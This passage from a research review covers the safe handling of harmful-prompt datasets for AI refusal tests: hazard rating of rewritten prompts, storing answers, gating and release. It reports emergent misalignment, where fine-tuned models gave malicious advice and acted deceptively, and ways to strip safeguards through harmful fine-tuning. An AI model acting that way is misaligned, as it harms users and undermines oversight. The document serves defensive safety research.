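### Rating prompts before and after

To limit the hazard from above as well, researchers need to measure it before and after rewriting. One way to do this is to have experts in the subject rate both versions:

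1. Before any rewriting, the researchers write down what each point on the hazard scale means and how large an increase they will accept. The scale should cover both what the prompt itself reveals and how much a complete answer would help someone do harm.
2. They mix originals and rewrites in random order, so that the experts do not know which is which. Ideally, no expert sees both versions of the same prompt.
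3. At least two experts rate each text independently, and the researchers report how well they agree.
4. The researchers reject a rewrite if its hazard has risen by more than the accepted amount, or if it is no longer a harmful request.

Each rewrite should be compared with the original prompt, not the previous version. If a rewrite may add up to one point of danger per round, a prompt could pass five rounds and end up five points more dangerous.

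The average change can be close to zero even when a few prompts become much more dangerous. Suppose experts rate 200 pairs and find that 30 prompts rose by one point, 20 fell by one point and 150 stayed the same. The mean change is +0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.07, so the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. If one of the unchanged prompts had instead risen by four points, the mean would have increased by only 0.02, although that prompt might be the most dangerous in the set. Researchers should therefore also report how many prompts rose sharply. Even if none of the 200 did, the 95% upper bound on the share that rise sharply would be 1.5%, or about 190 prompts in a set the size of CySecBench.

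Two experts would need about 840 hours in total to rate both versions of all 12,662 prompts, at one minute per version. A language model could instead screen all the pairs and send the suspicious ones to the experts, as in the cascades described earlier, provided that the experts also rated a random sample of the pairs it didn't flag.

*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems respond to indirect expressions of distress and self-harm. The researchers had language models rewrite online posts as messages to a counsellor, search queries or answers to a screening form. A rewrite failed if it turned vague distress into an acute crisis or played down a real crisis. A judge model applied this rule to 22 candidate rewriters and rejected any whose rewrites failed more than 5% of the time. Three rewriters remained after further checks on format and on traces of the original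 website.

Two of the researchers then reviewed samples of the rewrites and found a failure rate of 10.1%, about twice what the judge model had been set to allow. They had earlier adjusted the judge to raise fewer false alarms about severity, which may have made it too lenient. The two reviewers agreed only to a limited extent, so the 10.1% figure is uncertain too. The result suggests that people should check a model's severity ratings before relying on them.

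Tan and colleagues measured how much danger a writer seems to be in, not how much a text would help someone hurt others. No published study appears to compare the hazard of harmful prompts before and after enhancement, although one could have been missed in such a large literature or kept inside a company. Without that comparison, we don't know whether a typical enhancement changes the hazard at all, or by how much.

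### Answers stored with the prompts

Researchers often save a model's answers with the prompts so that they can grade the answers or train a guard model on them. If the model usually refuses, saving them adds little danger. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) rates the severity of prompts and answers in 1,250 exchanges on a scale from 0 to 3. The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of exchanges and more severe in 3.2%. Only seven answers scored 3.

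Screening only a dataset's prompts can miss harm added by the answers, as it would have in all 40 exchanges that became more severe. In some of them, a harmless or mildly harmful prompt led to an answer with harmful details that nobody had requested. In eight, the model complied with an already harmful request and gave an answer more severe than the prompt.

Answers from a helpful-only model are much more hazardous, because the model rarely refuses. They may contain the instructions that a prompt only requests, and a more specific prompt is likely to produce more specific instructions. Scoring each answer for completeness can add to the danger, because anyone who obtains the dataset can quickly find the most complete ones.

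The answers can also be used against other models. Dai and Patel found that three of the four models they tested became more likely to comply with a harmful request when shown examples of an assistant complying with other harmful requests.

Many projects do not need to keep the full answers. A researcher who wants to measure a refusal rate can grade each answer, save the verdict and delete the text. But nobody can then recheck the grading, which matters because automated graders often disagree about harmful answers. Keeping a small random sample would allow some checking while storing far fewer harmful instructions.

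### Fine-tuning on harmful pairs

A developer who fine-tunes an assistant on pairs of harmful prompts and compliant answers, deliberately or by mistake, teaches it to comply with similar requests. The assistant can also start behaving harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Researchers first reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code that the user had not asked for. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, the resulting models gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material, did not show the effect. The result with educational material suggests that the apparent purpose of an example affects what a model learns from it. A rewrite that changes only a prompt's purpose could therefore change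 what a model learns from the same answer.

Later work reproduced emergent misalignment in several families of models, with training data that included bad advice as well as code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that the measured rate depends on the dataset, the model, the judge and the scoring threshold. Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and it can be hard to tell a malicious answer from an incompetent one.

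Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. *Follow the Gradient* cites work in which models fine-tuned on different harmful data developed a similar internal representation of misbehaviour. If this usually happens, almost any set of harmful pairs could damage a model's behaviour in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found no such representation that transferred between models. In its experiments, the main factor was how close a test prompt was to the training data in the original model's representations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers (average rank correlation −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset). On this account, a set of pairs about many kinds of crime would affect more of a model's behaviour than a set about one.

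Emergent misalignment is also easier to avoid than the first reports might suggest. The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early prevented much of the misalignment. For GPT-4o, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the performance on the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites several ways to realign an affected model quickly. These methods help developers who misalign a model by accident, but they don't prevent someone from doing it deliberately.

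Changing the pretraining data may not prevent the effect either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models pretrained on different data, one of them on filtered data. Fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets misaligned all four models, including those that had behaved much better beforehand. The paper is about how text discussing AI affects a model's behaviour, so the result may not apply to filters for dangerous knowledge.

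These experiments are good evidence that training on harmful pairs is dangerous, but not that enhancement increases the danger, because none of them compared original prompts with enhanced ones. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on pairs built from the original prompts and another copy on the same number of pairs built from the rewrites, then compare the results.

### Harmfulness scores as an index

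A classifier makes harmful text easier for anyone to find. In the earlier example of a million prompts, two stages of filtering raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 82%. Releasing the classifier's scores with the data would let anyone sort the prompts the same way without running a classifier.

LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators, shows how safety scores can help someone find harmful images. The dataset contained links to 5.8 billion images on the web, along with captions and a score for how likely each image was to be unsafe. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for links to child sexual abuse images. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the service he used to recognise known abuse images accepted five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking every link would have taken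 about 37 years. The dataset's own scores and keywords helped him decide where to start.

Thiel found 1,008 links to confirmed or likely abuse images, or one in every 5.8 million. He was working with child protection organisations to have the material removed, but the scores would have been just as helpful to someone looking for it. Anyone training a model could also have used the scores to exclude unsafe images. Thiel considered them useful for that, but the developers of the first models trained on the dataset had included the images with high scores anyway.

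An update that deleted only the illegal links would have published a list of them, because the dataset's files were under version control, which records every change. Thiel told Hendrix that he had not found a way to clean the dataset without showing people where to find the material.

LAION (2024), the organisation behind the dataset, dealt with this by removing much more than it needed to. It obtained lists of hashes from child protection organisations, which are short codes that identify a file or link without revealing what it contains. It used these hashes to find 2,236 suspect links without opening any. The less strict of its two new versions of the dataset leaves out these links and about 65 million others, so someone comparing it with the original would find about 29,000 other removed links for every suspect one. This protection works only as long as nothing else distinguishes the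 suspect links from the rest.

Hash lists are harder to use for harmful prompts, because changing one word changes the hash. Removing extra prompts would still help to hide which ones were dangerous. If a team deletes only the 20 published prompts it has found to be too dangerous, anyone who kept the previous version of the dataset can identify them by comparing the two. Replacing a few thousand prompts at once would make those 20 much harder to pick out.

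The expert ratings proposed above would also be an index, because they would show how dangerous each prompt is and which rewrites increased the danger most. A malicious reader would look for them first. Researchers can publish the average change and the number of large increases while keeping the individual ratings private.

### Turning a predictor into a generator

A program that recognises harmful things can also help to produce them. The best-known demonstration comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug discovery company that uses machine learning to propose new molecules. While preparing a conference talk about misuse, its researchers changed their program to favour toxic molecules instead of safe ones. The program designed deadly molecules in less than six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). The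 exercise closely resembled the company's routine work, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argues that the danger was less than the headlines implied. He agrees that the tools can be misused, but points out that people in the field already knew that a program designed to avoid toxicity could be made to select for it. He adds that a substance's predicted toxicity is little guide to whether anyone could make it or use it as a weapon, and he expects virtually all the designs to be useless in practice. He also sees little reason for anyone to look for new chemical weapons when the old ones are effective enough.

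His objection applies better to some kinds of harmful text than to others. Someone who has a written plan for a weapon, or the structure of a molecule on a screen, still has to do most of the work of making it. A threatening message or malicious software may be ready to use as soon as a model has written it, so a classifier that helps a model write more effective versions increases the danger more directly.

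Feng and colleagues studied a related use of classifiers while developing a defence against harmful fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning usually requires harmful prompts paired with answers. They found that it also works with only the prompts and a model that scores answers for harmfulness, and that the fine-tuned model then keeps more of its general abilities. Deleting the answers from a dataset is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. Their defence reduced the harmfulness of models trained this way by 52% on average, compared with 6% for earlier defences.

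Publishing another general-purpose guard model probably adds little to this danger, because several are already public. A classifier trained by specialists on a narrow subject could add more. Its scores may reflect the specialists' judgement about which details make a plan work, and someone without that expertise could learn from the scores by trial and error.

### By-products of building a filter

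Developers who build a filter also create hazardous material, even if they never rewrite a prompt. Anthropic's researchers generated harmful documents to compare filters, loss comparison requires a model trained on harmful text, and the keyword list for *Deep Ignorance* is also a guide to what to search for.

The largest by-product of filtering is the discarded text, which becomes smaller and more concentrated in harmful documents as the filter becomes more precise. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding the classifier to the keyword list would have cut the discarded web documents from about 35 million to fewer than four million, and the smaller collection would probably still have included most of the dangerous ones. That is better for the developer, but the smaller collection would also be more useful to anyone who stole it.

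A saved copy of the discarded documents might be especially useful for undoing the filter, because it contains exactly the data that O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to lack. An attacker could rebuild much of the collection by running a similar filter on public web pages, but with the saved copy they would not have to build the filter and run it on hundreds of millions of documents.

Developers may need to keep some of this text to find out what the filter wrongly removed, or to restore a subject later for approved users. A random sample of a few thousand documents is enough to measure false positives.

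### The case that enhancement adds little

Researchers who enhance prompts can reasonably argue that the danger is small. A prompt usually contains far less information than its answer. Much of the information in a prompt is already public, and a person who could carry out a plan could probably find it without the dataset. If the rewriter is a widely available model, that person could also ask it for advice directly, although it might refuse.

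However, the amount of information in a prompt can be a poor guide to its value. Suppose there are 16 plausible ways to reach some harmful goal and only one works. A prompt that names the right one supplies four bits of information (log₂ 16 = 4), less than a single letter takes up in a text file. But a person trying the methods in random order would need 8.5 attempts on average, so the prompt spares them 7.5 attempts. That difference is trivial if each attempt takes a few seconds on a computer, but it could decide whether the person succeeds if each attempt takes months of laboratory work and may attract police attention.

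Public information also varies in how hard it is to find and combine. Most people who know enough to use a common attack on websites can find a description of it in minutes, so naming it in a prompt gives them almost no new information. Facts scattered across many specialised papers are also public, but finding and combining them takes expertise. A rewriter that has learned from those papers can state the combined result in one sentence.

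Leaving every prompt as it is would keep a dataset less hazardous, but it might also make the test unreliable. Vague or muddled prompts are hard to grade consistently, so a developer who relies on them may miss a weakness in a model's safeguards.

The argument for enhancement is strongest when it changes only how clear or overt a prompt is. It is also fairly strong for common attacks that are well documented and easy to try. It is weakest when the rewriter knows more than the prompt's likely readers and replaces a method that would fail. This may happen more often as models improve. In the CySecBench trial, o1-preview clearly improved the prompts, but o1-mini, a smaller model released with it, did not.

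Researchers can often make a prompt easier to grade without making its plan more feasible. They can specify the form of the answer, such as a script with a stated function, and set the request in an invented computer system with flaws they designed. A grader can then check whether the answer would work on that system, but the answer would be of little use against a real one. This approach suits computer security better than biology or chemistry, where an invented setting may still depend on real facts. Models may behave differently if they recognise the target as fictional, so researchers would need to compare the results with those from a small set of realistic prompts.

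## Storing and releasing harmful data

By the end of a project, a team that has filtered and enhanced harmful prompts has several files besides the finished set. It has to decide which of them to keep, who may see each one, and what to publish. Every file can help other researchers check the work, but it can also help someone misuse it:

| Material | What reproducibility gains | What misuse gains |
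|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | Others can see what the rewriting changed | Little, if the prompts are already public |
| Rewritten prompts | Others can repeat the test | Clearer and sometimes more workable plans |
| Scores and votes | Others can recheck labels or change the threshold | A guide to the most harmful prompts |
| Rejected prompts | Others can estimate the classifier's recall | Examples of harmful requests that the classifier missed |
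| Answers | Others can recheck the grading | The instructions themselves |

### What to keep, and who may see it

A team needs the original prompts to measure whether rewriting made them more hazardous. If the originals came from a published dataset, the team can store the dataset's version and each prompt's identifier instead of another copy of the text. The link between an original and its rewrite needs more protection than either text alone, because someone who has both may learn how to repair a flawed plan.

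Labelling mistakes are easier to find when a dataset includes each model's vote as well as the final label. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* reports that at least three of its five models agreed on a label for all 3,133 prompts. This is probably wrong, because the paper also mentions 98 prompts on which two models returned errors, and some of those had only two matching votes. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes an enlarged version of the collection that includes each model's vote, and it counts 98 of the original 3,133 prompts as ambiguous.

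The team can keep a random sample of the rejected prompts to estimate recall. Once people have reviewed the sample, it will show which harmful requests get past the classifier, so the team should restrict access to those prompts. For most refusal tests, the team can keep the verdicts and only a small sample of the answers.

The University of Bamberg's *Donate or Create Dataset Request* covers ordinary language data, but its terms would also suit harmful prompts. Users must store the data securely, limit access to people who need it and delete it when the project ends. They must not redistribute it. The terms also restrict uses that would make the data available to closed models such as ChatGPT. A team that uses a commercial model to classify or rewrite its prompts shares them with the provider, and should find out how long the provider keeps them.

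Few people on a team need every file. Annotators need the prompts but not the classifier's scores, which might influence their labels. Someone comparing refusal rates needs the verdicts but not the answers. The team can also store hazard ratings separately from the prompts, so that someone who copies one file does not get a list of prompts ranked by hazard.

### How malicious-code sets handled access

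Young and Moody recorded the terms of access for all thirteen malicious-code prompt sets in their 2026 review. All were openly available at first release, with no registration or approval, although several contained working malware or attack templates. None had a documented takedown policy explaining how to request removal of material and how quickly the maintainers would respond. The review lists a public issue tracker as the contact for six sets, but this does not oblige the maintainers to remove material.

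The reviewers looked for licences on preprint pages and dataset cards and found none for five sets, though those sets' code repositories might have one. A missing licence mainly hinders careful researchers, who cannot tell whether they may correct and redistribute the prompts. Even a stated licence can be hard to confirm. Young and Moody list CySecBench under one licence in their review and another in their prompt bank. Both permit reuse, so the discrepancy matters little here, but it would matter if one prohibited commercial use.

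They recommend that researchers

- state a licence at first release
- document a takedown policy, with a named maintainer and an email address for removal requests
- consider gated access, which requires users to request permission, for sets that mostly ask for working malware
- number each version and keep the file format stable
- give a maintenance contact separate from the paper's general correspondence address.

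Young and Moody present their proposals as a judgement for the field to debate, not as an empirical finding. The review contains no evidence that gating reduces misuse. Their example of gated access is their own prompt bank, and they disclose this interest in the recommendation.

The prompt bank is gated on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and is meant for researchers working on refusals and related defences. Its authors promise to remove prompts within 30 days if a source dataset's creators ask, and to give those creators 14 days' notice before opening access. But every prompt comes from one of four earlier datasets that are openly available, so the gate restricts access only to the selection and the new labels.

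### Expert review, registration and held-back items

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that its developers removed every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, so that the test would be safe enough to publish. For biology and chemistry, two more experts then checked each question. Letting a single expert veto a question removes some harmless ones, but this is reasonable because nobody can reverse a mistaken release.

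*The WMDP Benchmark*, a summary by the Center for AI Safety, which convened the project, describes three levels of hazard. The public questions come from the middle level, which covers knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or part of it. The developers withheld the questions that reviewers considered especially hazardous and used them as a private test. Training that removed the knowledge behind the public questions from a model also removed the knowledge behind the private ones.

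This is good evidence that safer questions can stand in for more dangerous ones in tests of whether a model has lost knowledge. It is weaker evidence that they can do so in tests of refusal, because a model may answer the safer question and still refuse the dangerous one. Outsiders also cannot repeat the private part of the experiment.

The project put its collection of biology papers behind a registration form from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Applicants must give their name, email address, institutions, collaborators and, if they are academics, principal investigator. They also agree not to pass the data on without permission. The checks are probably light, since applicants can enter "N/A" if they have no institution and are asked to write if the data has not arrived within 24 hours. Because the collection consists of papers, the form probably protects the selection more than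 the information in the papers.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues published their models, their filtering code and the data used to train the unfiltered model. They withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", which probably means the documents that the filter removed. Withholding the cleaned version would also make sense, because anyone could compare it with the original to find what was removed.

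Withholding the removed collection only makes it harder to obtain, because an attacker could still rebuild much of it from public data. O'Brien and colleagues describe withholding it as a precaution, since they worked only with existing, fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous biology.

### What gating can and cannot stop

On Hugging Face, anyone can view the page of a gated dataset, but users must log in, share their contact details and accept the owner's conditions before opening the files. Some owners also approve each user by hand. Hugging Face's *Dataset Access Request*, a notice attached to one research dataset, requires applicants to email the owner first.

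Requiring people to apply for access keeps out casual visitors and the automated programs that collect web pages for training data. Keeping out those programs matters when the data is a safety test, because a model trained on the prompts may do well on them without being any safer. The owner also has a list of people to contact if the data is corrected or withdrawn. But applicants can lie about who they are, and honest ones can lose control of their copies.

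The risk of a leak grows with the number of users. If each user has a 1% chance of leaking the data, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 users, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. After a leak, the owner can ask websites to remove copies but cannot delete them from private computers. Giving each recipient a slightly different version would help to trace the source but would make recipients' results harder to compare.

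There is also a serious argument for open release. François and colleagues cite the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which describes a consensus among security specialists that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. Many attackers would obtain the tools anyway. The same reasoning supports open release of prompts about well-documented attacks. It is less convincing for a rewrite that includes a method attackers had not considered, and for biology, where defenders cannot remove a weakness with a software update.

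### Rules for publishing and generating the data

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS permits gated access only as an exception for datasets submitted to its evaluations and datasets track (NeurIPS, 2026). The restriction must be necessary for the public good, and the application procedure must be open to a large section of the public, provide a quick response and remain in place for many years. NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if its authors misuse the exception.

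The NeurIPS call for papers also requires authors to give reviewers access to the data without a personal request to the research team, and to make the data public by the deadline for the final version. A dataset whose owners approve researchers one at a time might not meet these conditions. Authors may keep a test set private as long as the paper describes it and the public data remains the main contribution.

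Authors can also run into problems by restricting access too little. NeurIPS, in its instructions to reviewers, gives the example of a dataset for testing child-safety safeguards that seems to lack appropriate gating. It tells reviewers who are unsure how to resolve the problem to refer the paper for an ethics review.

NeurIPS requires every new dataset to have a machine-readable documentation file that states its licence, sources, known limitations, intended uses, risks of misuse and any measures against them, and whether the data is synthetic. For synthetic data, the rules call for documenting the prompts used or the generator. This wording appears to let authors name the model that enhanced their prompts without publishing the rewriting instructions. Authors must also follow the hosting site's terms, which may be stricter than the conference's rules.

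Model providers can block work on harmful prompts long before publication, as happened to the lab that lost access to OpenAI's models over its red teaming. In *Code as a Weapon*, the service that supplied one of the five labelling models persistently rejected 123 of 6,675 prompts, including 115 of the 520 from AdvBench, although the researchers only wanted them labelled. The service accepted harmless requests at the same time, which suggests that it was filtering by content. A team should therefore record rejected requests separately, so that a missing label is not mistaken for a disagreement or a technical fault.

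Some providers make exceptions for organisations they have vetted. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation and intended uses. Permission to use a model for such work does not by itself allow the team to publish the results.

Export law can also apply to technical information. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that outside lawyers helped check the WMDP dataset against US controls on military and dual-use exports before its release. A team working on chemistry or biology should seek similar advice before uploading anything, because people in many countries may download the files within hours.

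### Protecting the people who read the text

Checking labels and rating hazard requires people to read harmful text, sometimes for hundreds of hours. Descriptions of abuse, violence or self-harm can distress them, and tired or desensitised reviewers may label less accurately. Technical prompts are often less upsetting, but a reviewer who learns a dangerous method has to keep it confidential.

Classifiers reduce how much reviewers have to read, but a reviewer who sees only flagged texts may rarely see a harmless one. Mixing in harmless texts would give the reviewer some relief and also show whether they had started to label everything as harmful.

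The team should describe the material before anyone agrees to read it, limit the length of sessions, and let reviewers decline a subject without losing pay. It should also pay for psychological support and give students and contractors the same protections as permanent staff. If reviewers can decline subjects, the team needs to recruit more than the minimum, or it may have only one person's labels for the most distressing category.

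### A release decision for 1,000 prompts

Suppose a team has enhanced 1,000 prompts about computer security and wants to publish them as a test of refusal. Two experts have rated each original prompt and its rewrite without knowing which was which. When the experts disagree, the team uses the higher rating.

| Hazard of the rewrite | Prompts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 820 | Clearer requests about well-documented attacks |
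| Medium | 150 | Requests naming a more workable method than the original did |
| High | 30 | Requests combining obscure facts into a plan for serious damage |

Using the higher rating reduces the chance of publishing a dangerous prompt by mistake, although experts with similar training may overlook the same ones.

The team first tries to make the medium-hazard prompts safer. It rewrites 100 of them to involve an invented computer system or to restore the original method, and the experts then rate these as low-hazard. The other 50 would no longer test anything useful if the team changed them. The set now has 920 low-hazard prompts, 50 medium and 30 high.

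The team puts the 50 medium-hazard prompts behind a gate along with 150 randomly chosen low-hazard prompts, because gating only the 50 would identify them as the ones worth stealing. The 150 also provide a check on later models. If a model refuses far more of the open low-hazard prompts than of the gated ones, its developer may have trained it on the open set.

| Part of the set | Prompts | Access |
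|---|---|---|
| Open | 770 low | Anyone |
| Gated | 150 low, 50 medium | Registered users |
| Private | 30 high | The team only |

The team publishes a licence, a takedown contact, the average change in hazard and the number of large increases. It keeps the individual ratings and the links between originals and rewrites private. It also publishes its verdicts on the models' answers to the open prompts, but deletes all but a small sample of the answers.

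Outsiders who have only the open prompts will lose some information. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the low-hazard prompts, 80% of the medium and 60% of the high, for an overall refusal rate of 88.6%. Outsiders would measure about 90%, which is close to the overall rate, but they would miss the model's much weaker performance on the most dangerous requests. The team should therefore report a separate rate for each level and offer to run other groups' models on the private prompts.

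A refusal rate of 60% measured on only 30 private prompts has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is too wide to rank similar models. The team should delete these prompts unless it will act on individual failures, for example by reporting them to the model's developer.

If the team submits the set to NeurIPS, the open prompts can be the main contribution and the private ones a held-back test. The gated prompts would need an exception, and the team would have to process applications quickly for years. If the team cannot promise that, it should move the 150 low-hazard prompts back to the open set and keep the 50 medium-hazard ones private, leaving 920 prompts open and 80 withheld.
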